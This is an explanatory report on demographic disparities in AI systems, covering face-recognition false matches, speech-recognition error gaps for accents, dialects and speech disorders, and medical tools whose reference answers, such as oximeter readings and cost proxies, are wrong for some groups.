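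Facial similarity still matters, and NIST considers anatomical similarity the main cause of false positives. In the 2019 test, comparing people of the same age, sex and country instead of random pairs raised the false match rate more than tenfold. But what matters is similarity in the features that the program measures, and a program trained on a billion photographs of Chinese people has presumably learned features that distinguish them.

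The results for Somali faces are harder to explain, because almost every program, including Yitu's, had its highest false match rate on them. Grother and colleagues rejected mislabelled photographs as an explanation. Most of the Somali women wore headdresses that covered their hair and ears, but the men almost never did, and their rates were very high too. Without a program trained on a comparable number of Somali faces, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to anatomy and how much to their absence from the training data.

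Lighting is a much better explanation for false negatives, or missed matches, than for false positives. In mugshots, which police take with a set-up designed for all skin tones, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In the border photographs, which fall short of the usual quality standards, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates than others. Grother and colleagues relate the difference to image quality. Poor lighting could therefore account for many false negatives, but not for false positives in good portraits.

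The natural experiment cannot separate the effect of the team from the effect of the training data. A Chinese company is likely to have more Chinese engineers than a London university, but also more photographs of Chinese people, more Chinese testers and more Chinese customers who can complain. Developers were not assigned to countries at random, and they may also differ in skill or funding.

A few details suggest the team is not the main cause. SenseTime and Deepglint are also Chinese, and their programs had the usual high false positive rates for East Asian faces. The few programs from India and Bangladesh had no advantage on South Asian faces. Yitu's program made about a quarter as many false matches as Imperial's for Nigerian men, although Yitu presumably employed few Nigerians. Details of the training data would settle much of this, but commercial developers don't generally provide them,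 according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

### An experiment on programmers

A better way to separate the team's effect from the data's is to give the same data to different people, and different data to similar people. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, did both, though not with faces. They recruited about 400 machine-learning programmers, most of them from a university training course and the rest freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict maths ability from biographical details like those on a job application. The programs made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also tested the programs on pairs of applicants who were identical except for their sex.

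Cowgill and colleagues randomly assigned the programmers to four conditions. The training data came from an international survey of adult skills. Some programmers received a representative sample. The others received a biased one, which a conference abstract of the study, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), calls a "dataset of convenience" of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths.

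| What the programmers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Basis for comparison |
| Representative data | Less biased predictions |
| Biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less and not because they were less biased |
| Biased data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting unrepresentative samples | Less bias from programmers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those given only the reminder |

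Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased data caused most of the bias. But a third of the benefit of better data came from changes in the programmers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives. The guide's mixed results suggest that a training course may not solve the problem.

The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or programmers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. The result for women is worth taking seriously because they made up 29 per cent of the programmers. It means very little for Black and Latino programmers, who made up only about 5 per cent of the group, or around 20 people spread over four conditions.

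Mixed teams did have one advantage. Two men's programs were more likely to make the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's worked better than averaging two men's. If each program's errors have variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, the error variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2.

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes a quarter of the variance, and with no correlation it removes half. But averaging does not remove a bias that both programs share, such as one learned from the same unrepresentative data.

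So a company that hires more women and gives them the same biased data shouldn't expect less biased programs. It might get more accurate programs by having people build models separately and then combining them, but a team working together on a single model may not get even that benefit.

Hiring a more diverse team may still help, because the experiment left out the ways such a team seems most likely to help. The programmers worked alone with data that somebody else had chosen. They did not decide whose records to collect, which groups to test or which complaints to believe. A Taiwanese colleague could have improved the data for the captioning developer who had no idea which pictures of Taiwanese celebrities were missing. If hiring works mainly by changing the data, an experiment that gives programmers a preset dataset will not detect the effect.

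### Errors that fell after an audit

Companies can also improve when outsiders tell them about a problem. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Existing benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women, so the researchers assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They measured errors for each combination of sex and skin tone.

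In *Gender Shades*, the programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test a little over a year later and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
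|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

This is fairly good evidence that the audit led to repairs. The evidence would be better with earlier figures for Kairos and Amazon, which may also have been improving or may have started from a worse position. The second test reused the same photographs, so it can't show how well the repairs carried over to other faces. Still, the workforce of a company like Microsoft changes little in a year, so the existing staff seem to have been able to fix most of the problem once they knew about it. That supports premise 3, that ordinary tests before release tend to miss such gaps, more than it supports any claim about who should be on the team.

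Grother and colleagues object that many people have cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which it did not test. A program that guesses sex classifies one photograph, while a recognition program uses a different method to compare two. They also mention a suspicion that the photographs of darker-skinned people were underexposed, and report IBM's finding that skin type alone had a minimal effect on its classifier. Underexposure may have contributed to the errors, but it can't have made the task impossible, because Microsoft's later program correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the same photographs.

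### The gaps of the best programs

*The Critics Were Wrong* (McLaughlin and Castro, 2020), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that NIST's own data showed little or no bias in the best face-recognition programs. NIST's findings partly support this. More accurate programs make fewer errors for everybody, so the differences between groups tend to be smaller in absolute terms. Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some database-search programs, including ones from Idemia in France and NEC in Japan.

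These exceptions suggest that developers can remove a gap without coming from the affected group. They do not show that the gap had disappeared from the programs most people encounter, since Grother and colleagues found differences between groups in the majority of the programs they tested. A buyer who doesn't know which programs have the gap may also end up with one that does.

Claims of fairness also depend on which groups a company compares. In 2022 NIST began to publish a measure that divides the false match rate of the worst-affected group by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, a kind of average suited to numbers that differ by large factors. A value of 1 means every group has the same rate. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported values from slightly over 6 to more than 300, while the equivalent values for false negatives were almost all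 between 1 and 2. One company, Corsight, announced that its program had equal false match rates for Black and white people, but it scored 20.63 on NIST's measure, so some other group had a far higher rate.

Two months later, Idemia announced near-identical false match rates for different groups, as Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reported. No program had scored below 6 in July, so this may have been a large improvement, but Idemia could also have been comparing only some of the groups.

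The field has kept growing, and by March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 programs to NIST's test of one-to-one matching, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. In controlled settings where people cooperate, error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, but differences between demographic groups have persisted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, also reported persistent differences after NIST's September update.

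The way NIST tests programs may help explain this. NIST sets a new threshold for each version to hold the overall false match rate at the chosen level, so greater accuracy shows up as fewer false negatives. A developer can therefore climb the rankings for years without reducing any group's false positives, the errors that can lead to a wrongful arrest. Grother and colleagues recognised the problem in 2019. NIST had been giving developers results by group since 2017, but a main reason developers took part was still to reduce false negatives overall. The researchers planned to start reporting accuracy in a way that would also push developers to equalise false positives. NIST now publishes those figures, and many programs still have large gaps between groups.

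## Speech recognition and benchmarks that leave speakers out

Developers rank speech recognition programs using shared benchmarks of recorded speech. A program can rise in these rankings while getting worse for speakers whose accents or disabilities are rare in the benchmarks.

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the program's transcript with a reference answer, typically a human transcript, and counts the words that the program substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). If the reference answer has N words,

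WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a patient says "I do not want the tablets today" and the program writes "I do want the tables today". It has deleted "not" and substituted "tables" for "tablets", so the word error rate (WER) is 2/7, or 29 per cent. If it also added "thank you" at the end, the WER would be 4/7, or 57 per cent. The WER can exceed 100 per cent if the program adds enough words. Every word has the same weight, so deleting "not" raises the WER no more than writing "tables" for "tablets", even though it reverses the patient's meaning.

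### Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five companies' systems on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The researchers cut the interviews into short clips and chose 2,141 from each group, matched on the speaker's age and sex and the length of the clip. The average word error rate (WER) was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors, but its rates were still 27 and 15 per cent. The difference was greater among the worst transcripts, with a WER above 50 per cent for 23 per cent of Black speakers' clips and 1.6 per cent of white speakers' clips.

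The systems generally had two parts that could have caused this disparity. An acoustic model matches sounds to possible words, and a language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. To find out which part was responsible, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and similar age had both said. The WER was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Since the words were identical, vocabulary and grammar could not explain the difference. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused it, probably because their training data included too little speech from Black people.

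The matched phrases show that the problem lay in the sound of the recordings. But that sound depends on the microphone as well as the speaker, and the recordings of Black and white speakers came from different collections of interviews.

### Recording quality

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, pursued this objection. The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which different teams had recorded over many years with different equipment. Li and colleagues ran a later version of the corpus through Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech recogniser. The WER was 56 per cent for interviews from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, but between 25 and 27 per cent for those from two places in Georgia.

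The Princeville interviewers had used cassette tape, so Li and colleagues looked for better recordings of people from the same town. They found a documentary in which a professional crew interviewed Black residents. On 316 utterances from the film, Whisper's WER was 29 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from people speaking more carefully on camera, but bad audio probably explains a good part of the errors in the cassette interviews.

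The objection weakens the 2020 study as a whole less, because only one of its five sites used tape. A linguist also counted features of African American English in 50 clips from each site with Black speakers.

| Site | Speakers | Equipment | Dialect features per 100 words | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | Tape | 19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | Digital | 8.8 | 31% |
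| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | Digital | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | Digital | Not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | Digital | Not counted | 15% |

Princeville had the worst recording equipment and the speakers who used the most dialect, so either could explain its high WER. But the Washington interviews were digital and still had a much higher WER than the Californian ones. Weighting each site's median by its number of speakers gives a gap between Black and white speakers of roughly 15 points with Princeville and 12 without it. Recording quality therefore seems to account for only part of the gap. Some doubt remains because digital recordings also vary in quality. Li and colleagues found that Whisper did badly on digital interviews from Manhattan's Lower East Side, where the interviewees had no microphone of their own.

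A fairer comparison would use Black and white speakers from one region and record them in the same way. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with residents of Washington State. Across four commercial systems from 2022, the average WER was 20 per cent for African American speakers, 15 per cent for white speakers, 23 per cent for Mexican American speakers and 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. Each group had only four speakers, and they read word lists, which probably brings out less dialect than conversation does. One of the four systems, IBM's, had the same WER for Black and white speakers. The study is weak evidence about the size of the gap, but it suggests that a gap remains when region and equipment are the same.

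Such errors can affect people who never see the transcript. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied programs that rate how well tutors talk to their students. The programs rated Black tutors' talk higher than white tutors' when they worked from human transcripts, but this advantage disappeared when they worked from automatic ones. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that recognition failures make Black users feel "othered" and that some users change how they talk so that the device understands them.

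### Sixteen systems in five years

Most of these tests used systems from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since trained larger models on more speech. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) checked whether this had closed the gaps between accents. They tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 by organisations including OpenAI, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University. They used eight datasets, drawn from four collections of accented English, that none of the developers had used as benchmarks. In each dataset, they compared the accent with the highest average WER to mainstream US English or, in a dataset from Britain and Ireland, to standard southern British English.

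The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish speakers compared with southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers compared with Americans reading from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed reliably over the five years in only two of the eight datasets. In one, the system that did best with Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the British and Irish dataset, the gap grew again with the last few releases and was back to its five-year average by the newest system.

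This doesn't prove that the other six gaps stayed the same. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a slow improvement. Some of the samples are also small. One collection has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per background. In another dataset, the only American voice belongs to one of the researchers. Still, the study shows that nobody can rely on new releases to close these gaps.

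Part of the reason is that later systems were sometimes much worse than earlier ones. The largest drop in accuracy was for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, reading short English sentences. Their word error rate was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, released in May 2023, than with Whisper Large v2, released the previous December. MMS was the next system released, not an update of Whisper, so nobody who stayed with Whisper experienced the drop. Meta had built MMS to transcribe more than 1,000 languages and reported that Whisper beat it on some standard benchmarks. But a company that switched from Whisper to MMS could have made its product nearly useless for these speakers without seeing a drop this large in the published results.

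NVIDIA's Canary, a 2025 speech recognition model, led a well-known public leaderboard with a word error rate of about 5 per cent. When a Nkore speaker read "draw me a sheep", Canary transcribed it as "turn me a say", while the older Whisper Large v2 transcribed it perfectly.

Metzger and colleagues measured these setbacks by averaging the increase in WER across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse on an accent. In the dataset with the 65-point drop, the average was 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 for Americans. The minority accent had the larger average setback in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically reliable in six. Speakers with minority accents experience these setbacks whatever the cause, but the comparison may exaggerate how neglected those accents are, because a high error rate has more room to swing up and down, and the researchers chose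 the accent with the highest rate.

### Benchmarks as an unstated language policy

Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of benchmarks. In the technical reports for the 16 systems, they counted 61 uses of a benchmark to measure performance in English. Only 12 involved a benchmark designed with a variety of accents in mind. Mainstream US English was always included, often in several settings, such as audiobooks, telephone calls and lectures.

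They describe this as a language policy, meaning a set of choices about which kinds of English a system has to handle. No regulator or publisher tells developers which benchmarks to use, but developers tend to use the same ones so that their results are comparable. This has much the same effect as a rule requiring systems to handle American English but not Nkore-accented English. The argument doesn't depend on anyone having intended this effect.

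The policy works partly by affecting which setbacks developers notice. When developers build a model for a new purpose, such as covering more languages, they also run the standard benchmarks to check that it isn't much worse than older models at what those models could do. These checks can catch a decline in recognizing American English, but not one in recognizing an accent the benchmarks leave out. In the earlier model of repeated fixing, the detection rate for such an accent is close to zero for both new and old faults.

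Adding more recordings or more languages to a benchmark may not help. FLEURS covers many languages and uses native speakers for each, but Metzger and colleagues found that its English was mainstream American. VoxPopuli includes accented English, but it makes up only 29 of the 1,800 transcribed hours. If the WER for those 29 hours rose by 20 points, the average WER for the whole collection would rise by about 0.3 points.

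All this makes it plausible that benchmarks cause the setbacks, but Metzger and colleagues did not test whether developers who use more varied benchmarks produce fewer setbacks. Their data are mixed. Whisper's developers used four benchmarks with varied accents and MMS's used none, which fits the theory. But Canary's developers used three, and Canary still failed on the sheep, possibly because those three contained plenty of accents but not that one.

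Even when developers test on the right speakers, reporting only the average can hide differences between them. OpenAI tested Whisper on CORAAL, the collection of African American speech, but published only an overall word error rate of 19.6 per cent. Li and colleagues broke the results down by place and found that the rate in Princeville was twice as high as in Georgia.

### Two features of one dialect

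A benchmark's average can also hide which parts of a dialect cause errors. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) studied two features in 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers. One is a pronunciation feature, dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". The other is grammatical, leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy".

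Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the word error rate (WER) far more than dropping a consonant did. In utterances without consonant clusters, the WER was between 9.7 and 13.6 points higher when the speaker left out the verb than when the speaker included it. A dropped consonant made the program more likely to get that word wrong, but it raised the WER of the whole utterance by about 3 points at most. The true effect of dropped consonants may be somewhat larger, because software decided which consonants the speakers had dropped, and its mistakes would tend to hide a real difference. The software agreed with one human listener 64 per cent of the time and with another 41 per cent.

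Mojarad and Tang mainly wanted to know whether the two features made each other worse. A program that had already misheard one word might process a missing one less accurately. They found no sign of this. The combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate interaction.

They also compared smaller and larger versions of two families of systems, Kaldi and wav2vec 2.0. Whisper appears in only its smallest version.

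| System | Main difference within the family | Overall WER | Extra WER when "is" or "are" is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi S | 250 hours of training speech | 56.4% | 9.7 points |
| Kaldi L | 2,500 hours | 55.3% | 13.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 95 million parameters | 47.9% | 11.1 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 317 million parameters | 42.1% | 13.0 points |
| Whisper tiny | No comparison | 28.5% | 11.7 points |

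In both model families, the larger version had a lower overall WER but did not appear to handle the missing verb any better. The penalty looks slightly larger, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that it grew.

This is a limited test of whether scale helps. None of the five systems resembles the best current ones, and Mojarad and Tang did not include newer recognisers in which a large language model writes the transcript. They also acknowledge that the examples with and without the verb came from different sites in different proportions, so recording quality could account for part of the penalty, the same objection Li and colleagues raised.

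The result seems to conflict with the 2020 conclusion that the problem was acoustic, not grammatical. But comparing phrases with identical words can't reveal errors caused by a speaker leaving a word out. Koenecke and colleagues also dismissed grammar because publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better overall than the white speakers'. Yet one of those models was much worse at predicting "he a pastor" than "he's a pastor". In the clips that the linguist coded, features of pronunciation were about seven times as common as features of grammar. Both studies could be right if pronunciation causes many small errors and grammar causes fewer but larger ones.

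African American English is rare in language models' training text, as well as in speech collections. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that it makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents in several open training collections. A larger model using the same mixture would still be trained on very few sentences like "she happy".

### Aphasia and invented sentences

Benchmarks have also mostly left out people with speech or language disorders. Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, makes it hard to find words, so people with aphasia may pause for a long time mid-sentence. Whisper sometimes fills silence with words nobody said.

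In 2024, for a study called *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection, through Whisper to measure how often it invented text. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 per cent of the transcripts, or roughly 130, contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Some 38 per cent of these inventions, or roughly 50, were harmful, for example describing violence or implying a false authority. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) adds that the errors disproportionately affected people with speech impairments such as aphasia, especially when their recordings contained long pauses.

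This problem barely changes the average WER. If every clip had 20 words and the program added a ten-word sentence to one clip in a hundred, the average WER would rise by half a percentage point. A benchmark of fluent speakers reading aloud would be even less likely to reveal the problem, since the recordings would contain few long pauses.

Once researchers knew about the fault, they could work on it. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a modified version of Whisper that invented no harmful text on the recordings identified in the earlier study. It got stuck repeating itself on ten of them, but its developers removed the repetitions with a simple filter. This is encouraging, but they tested the repair on recordings already known to cause trouble, so the result is weaker evidence of how often the modified version would invent text elsewhere.

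Aphasia also raises ordinary error rates. *Automatic recognition and detection of aphasic natural speech* (2024) reports that Whisper's large-v3 model had a word error rate of 38.4 per cent for people with aphasia and 25.0 per cent for people without it. The researchers' own model lowered these to 24.5 and 12.0 per cent. Both rates fell by 13 to 14 points, so the gap hardly changed, but the ratio between them rose from about 1.5 to 2.

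### What targeted data collection achieves

Dysarthria, weakness or lack of control in the speech muscles, causes still higher error rates. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that WER often exceeds 30 per cent for moderate cases and 60 per cent for severe ones. Between 2008 and 2023, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech but by a factor of five for other speech, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (2025).

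For a long time, speech recognition developers had very little atypical speech to train on. When researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign started the Speech Accessibility Project, the largest database of such speech had recordings of 16 people, all with cerebral palsy. The project records people with speech disabilities and shares the recordings with developers.

The Speech Accessibility Project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports that, in the project's first published study, a model trained on 151 hours of speech from people with Parkinson's disease was 30 per cent more accurate on similar recordings than a model without that training. Microsoft then used the project's data to improve its commercial service, and the Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported accuracy gains of 18 to 60 per cent, depending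 on the speaker's disability.

In 2025 the project ran a competition in which 22 teams produced valid results. The baseline, Whisper Large v2, had a WER of 17.8 per cent on the test, and the competition brought this down to 8.1 per cent. This improvement is much larger than in any of the dialect studies, but the data don't account for all of it, since the teams also competed to find better methods. Ten of the 22 failed to beat Whisper's WER, so having the recordings was not enough by itself. An average of 8 per cent may also hide much higher rates for people with severe dysarthria. The baseline of 17.8 per cent is well below the usual figures for even moderate cases, which suggests that many speakers were fairly easy to understand.

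Attempts to fix dialect errors with extra data have produced smaller gains. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a program that recognises dialects to select training speech, and cut the relative error gap between African American and mainstream American English by 39 per cent. Ezema and colleagues also reduced the gap for Black tutors by training on Black speech, but did not eliminate it.

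Li and colleagues found that extra training on CORAAL lowered Whisper's average WER on that collection from 34 to 27 per cent, but raised its WER on the Princeville documentary from 29 to 82 per cent. The model had apparently adapted to the particular recordings in CORAAL and not to the dialect, a problem the researchers would have missed if they hadn't also tested it on the film.

These results support the premise that a group's absence from the training data raises its error rate, since adding the missing speech usually lowers it. They also show why a developer should test this fix on new speakers and new recordings. The Speech Accessibility Project's competition did part of this by testing on people who were not in the training data.

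The project's own data has gaps. The university collecting the recordings is in Illinois, but state privacy laws have prevented the project from recruiting there, in Texas or in Washington. Its recordings are in English. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) reports that a second, broader competition is one of 16 selected for the 2026 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine-learning meeting.

Better data also doesn't mean every product has caught up. Zoom tested its own transcription service and seven others on the project's recordings. Its own had a WER of 5.7 per cent, and the others ranged from 12 to 21.7 per cent. Zoom ran the test and came first in it, but the figures suggest that a person with a speech disability could still get very different results depending on which company's software an employer or hospital bought.

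## Medical AI and reference answers that are wrong for a group

A disaggregated evaluation can reveal a gap between groups only if the reference answers are right. Anyone can check a transcript by replaying the recording, but a doctor can often check a diagnosis only against another test or another doctor's opinion, and these may be wrong more often for some groups than for others.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 100 patients in each group have a certain disease. The hospital has diagnosed 90 of the ill patients in A but only 60 in B, and it has never diagnosed a healthy person. Testers use these diagnoses as reference answers for two programs. The first, trained on similar records, identifies nine in ten of the diagnosed patients and nobody else. The second identifies everyone who is ill and nobody else.

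| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with a diagnosis | 90 | 60 |
| Patients the first program finds | 81 | 54 |
| First program's false negative rate in the test | 10% | 10% |
| First program's true false negative rate | 19% | 46% |
| Perfect program's apparent false positives | 10 | 40 |

In the test, the first program seems to treat the groups equally, although it misses nearly half of the ill patients in group B. A larger sample would only make the wrong figure more precise. The perfect program looks worse for B than for A, and if developers tried to remove its apparent false positives, it would miss real disease. In the earlier model of repeated fixing, the detection rate for such faults is zero, no matter how many rounds of testing the developers run.

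Faulty instruments, proxies and experts' labels can all produce reference answers like these.

### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter sits on a fingertip and uses beams of light to estimate oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It is not an AI system, but clinical programs can take its readings as input, and testers can use the same readings as reference answers. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's page *Pulse Oximeters*, skin pigmentation, poor circulation, skin thickness and nail polish can affect its accuracy.

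In 2020 researchers compared oximeter readings with direct laboratory measurements of oxygen in arterial blood. They used records from patients receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital and from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals, pairing oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. They counted how often the blood's oxygen saturation was below 88 per cent when the oximeter had shown 92 to 96 per cent, which doctors call occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

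| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Low oxygen that the oximeter missed was about three times as common in Black patients as in white patients, and adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation hardly changed them. Some of the difference could still arise because more of the Black patients had low oxygen to begin with, which would make it more common among them at any given reading. But the oximeter also distinguished low from adequate oxygen less well in Black patients. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common a condition is, was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for white patients.

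AUC can also miss this kind of error completely. An oximeter that read three points too high for every Black patient would still rank those patients in the right order, so its AUC for them would equal an accurate device's.

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a review of such studies, concluded that hidden low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients than white patients. It found too little comparable evidence to conclude firmly how much harm this difference does, but patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently had worse outcomes than those without it.

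Suppose a hospital program uses oximeter readings to predict which patients will soon need more oxygen. It will tend to underestimate the risk for patients whose oxygen levels the oximeter overestimates. If testers judge its predictions by whether a later oximeter reading is low, the same error will hide many missed cases that arterial blood samples could reveal.

Sleep medicine may provide a real example. In sleep apnoea, a person's breathing repeatedly stops or weakens at night, and clinics often use an oximeter to judge its severity. Investigators at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, compared oxygen-based scoring with airflow measurements. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20 per cent fewer of the airflow-defined events in Black participants than in white ones. Part of this gap could be a real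 difference in how far oxygen falls when breathing weakens. But if the oximeter is at fault, a program trained on oxygen-based scores would undercount the same events, and a test against those scores would not show it.

The 2020 comparison noted that the original developers of oximeters had worked with populations that were not racially diverse. That fits the explanation that the affected group was absent from development, but it explains how the error arose better than why it persisted. Anaesthetists had published a paper on skin pigmentation and oximeter accuracy in 2005, and since 2013 the FDA has recommended, but not required, that manufacturers test their devices on people with a range of skin tones. A study led by Johns Hopkins researchers, as reported by the trade magazine Sleep Review, searched the FDA's summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin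 colour. Only 25 per cent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1 per cent before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have tested dark-skinned people without mentioning it in the summary, but a hospital could not tell that from reading it.

In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter recommendations, under which manufacturers would test more people and record skin tone both by eye on a standard scale and by calculation from an objective measurement. A device that performed comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent label saying so. The proposal is still a draft, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it only as "under construction." Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it is now a second-tier priority, which the agency will do if resources permit. The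 2013 recommendations still apply six years after the hospital comparison, and a failure to detect the error cannot explain this part of the delay.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

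The score was a prediction of how much the patient's healthcare would cost. To check it for racial bias, the researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcome on average:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the risk score, Y is an outcome and E means the average. A score that satisfies this equation is equally well calibrated for both groups. This program roughly satisfied it when Y is cost, according to *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers works. An evaluator who broke the results down by race and checked them against costs would have found little wrong.

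If the program was supposed to predict illness, it failed. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the 3.8 for white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more active illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Care cost about $4,400 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Untreated illnesses don't produce bills, so a program that predicts bills will underestimate the needs of people who get less treatment.

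The hospital's data included Black patients, but adding records of more Black patients would not have helped, because their bills would also have understated their illnesses. Suresh and Guttag illustrated this problem with the engineer whose hiring program learned from biased ratings.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data from more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer and the researchers then tried a score that predicted a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. As with the face-classification companies in *Gender Shades*, the manufacturer was able to reduce the fault after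 outsiders found it.

A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health, because doctors can record illnesses only in the patients they see. If undiagnosed illness was more common among Black patients than white patients, the true gap in health was larger than the researchers measured. Blood tests offer some further evidence of a gap, though they also require a visit. The average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 6.4 per cent for Black patients and 5.9 per cent for white patients.

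The program's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, and cost was the wrong thing to predict for that purpose. The researchers accept that choosing cost was reasonable in some ways. Sicker people tend to cost more, and a health system that only wanted to reduce spending would have good reason to predict it.

The researchers found the problem because they had the program's scores, the bills and the patients' medical records together. Commercial developers rarely give outsiders that much access.

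### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Reference answers for medical images usually start with an expert's opinion. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, and on all three combined (707,626 images), and measured how often the models marked ill patients as healthy.

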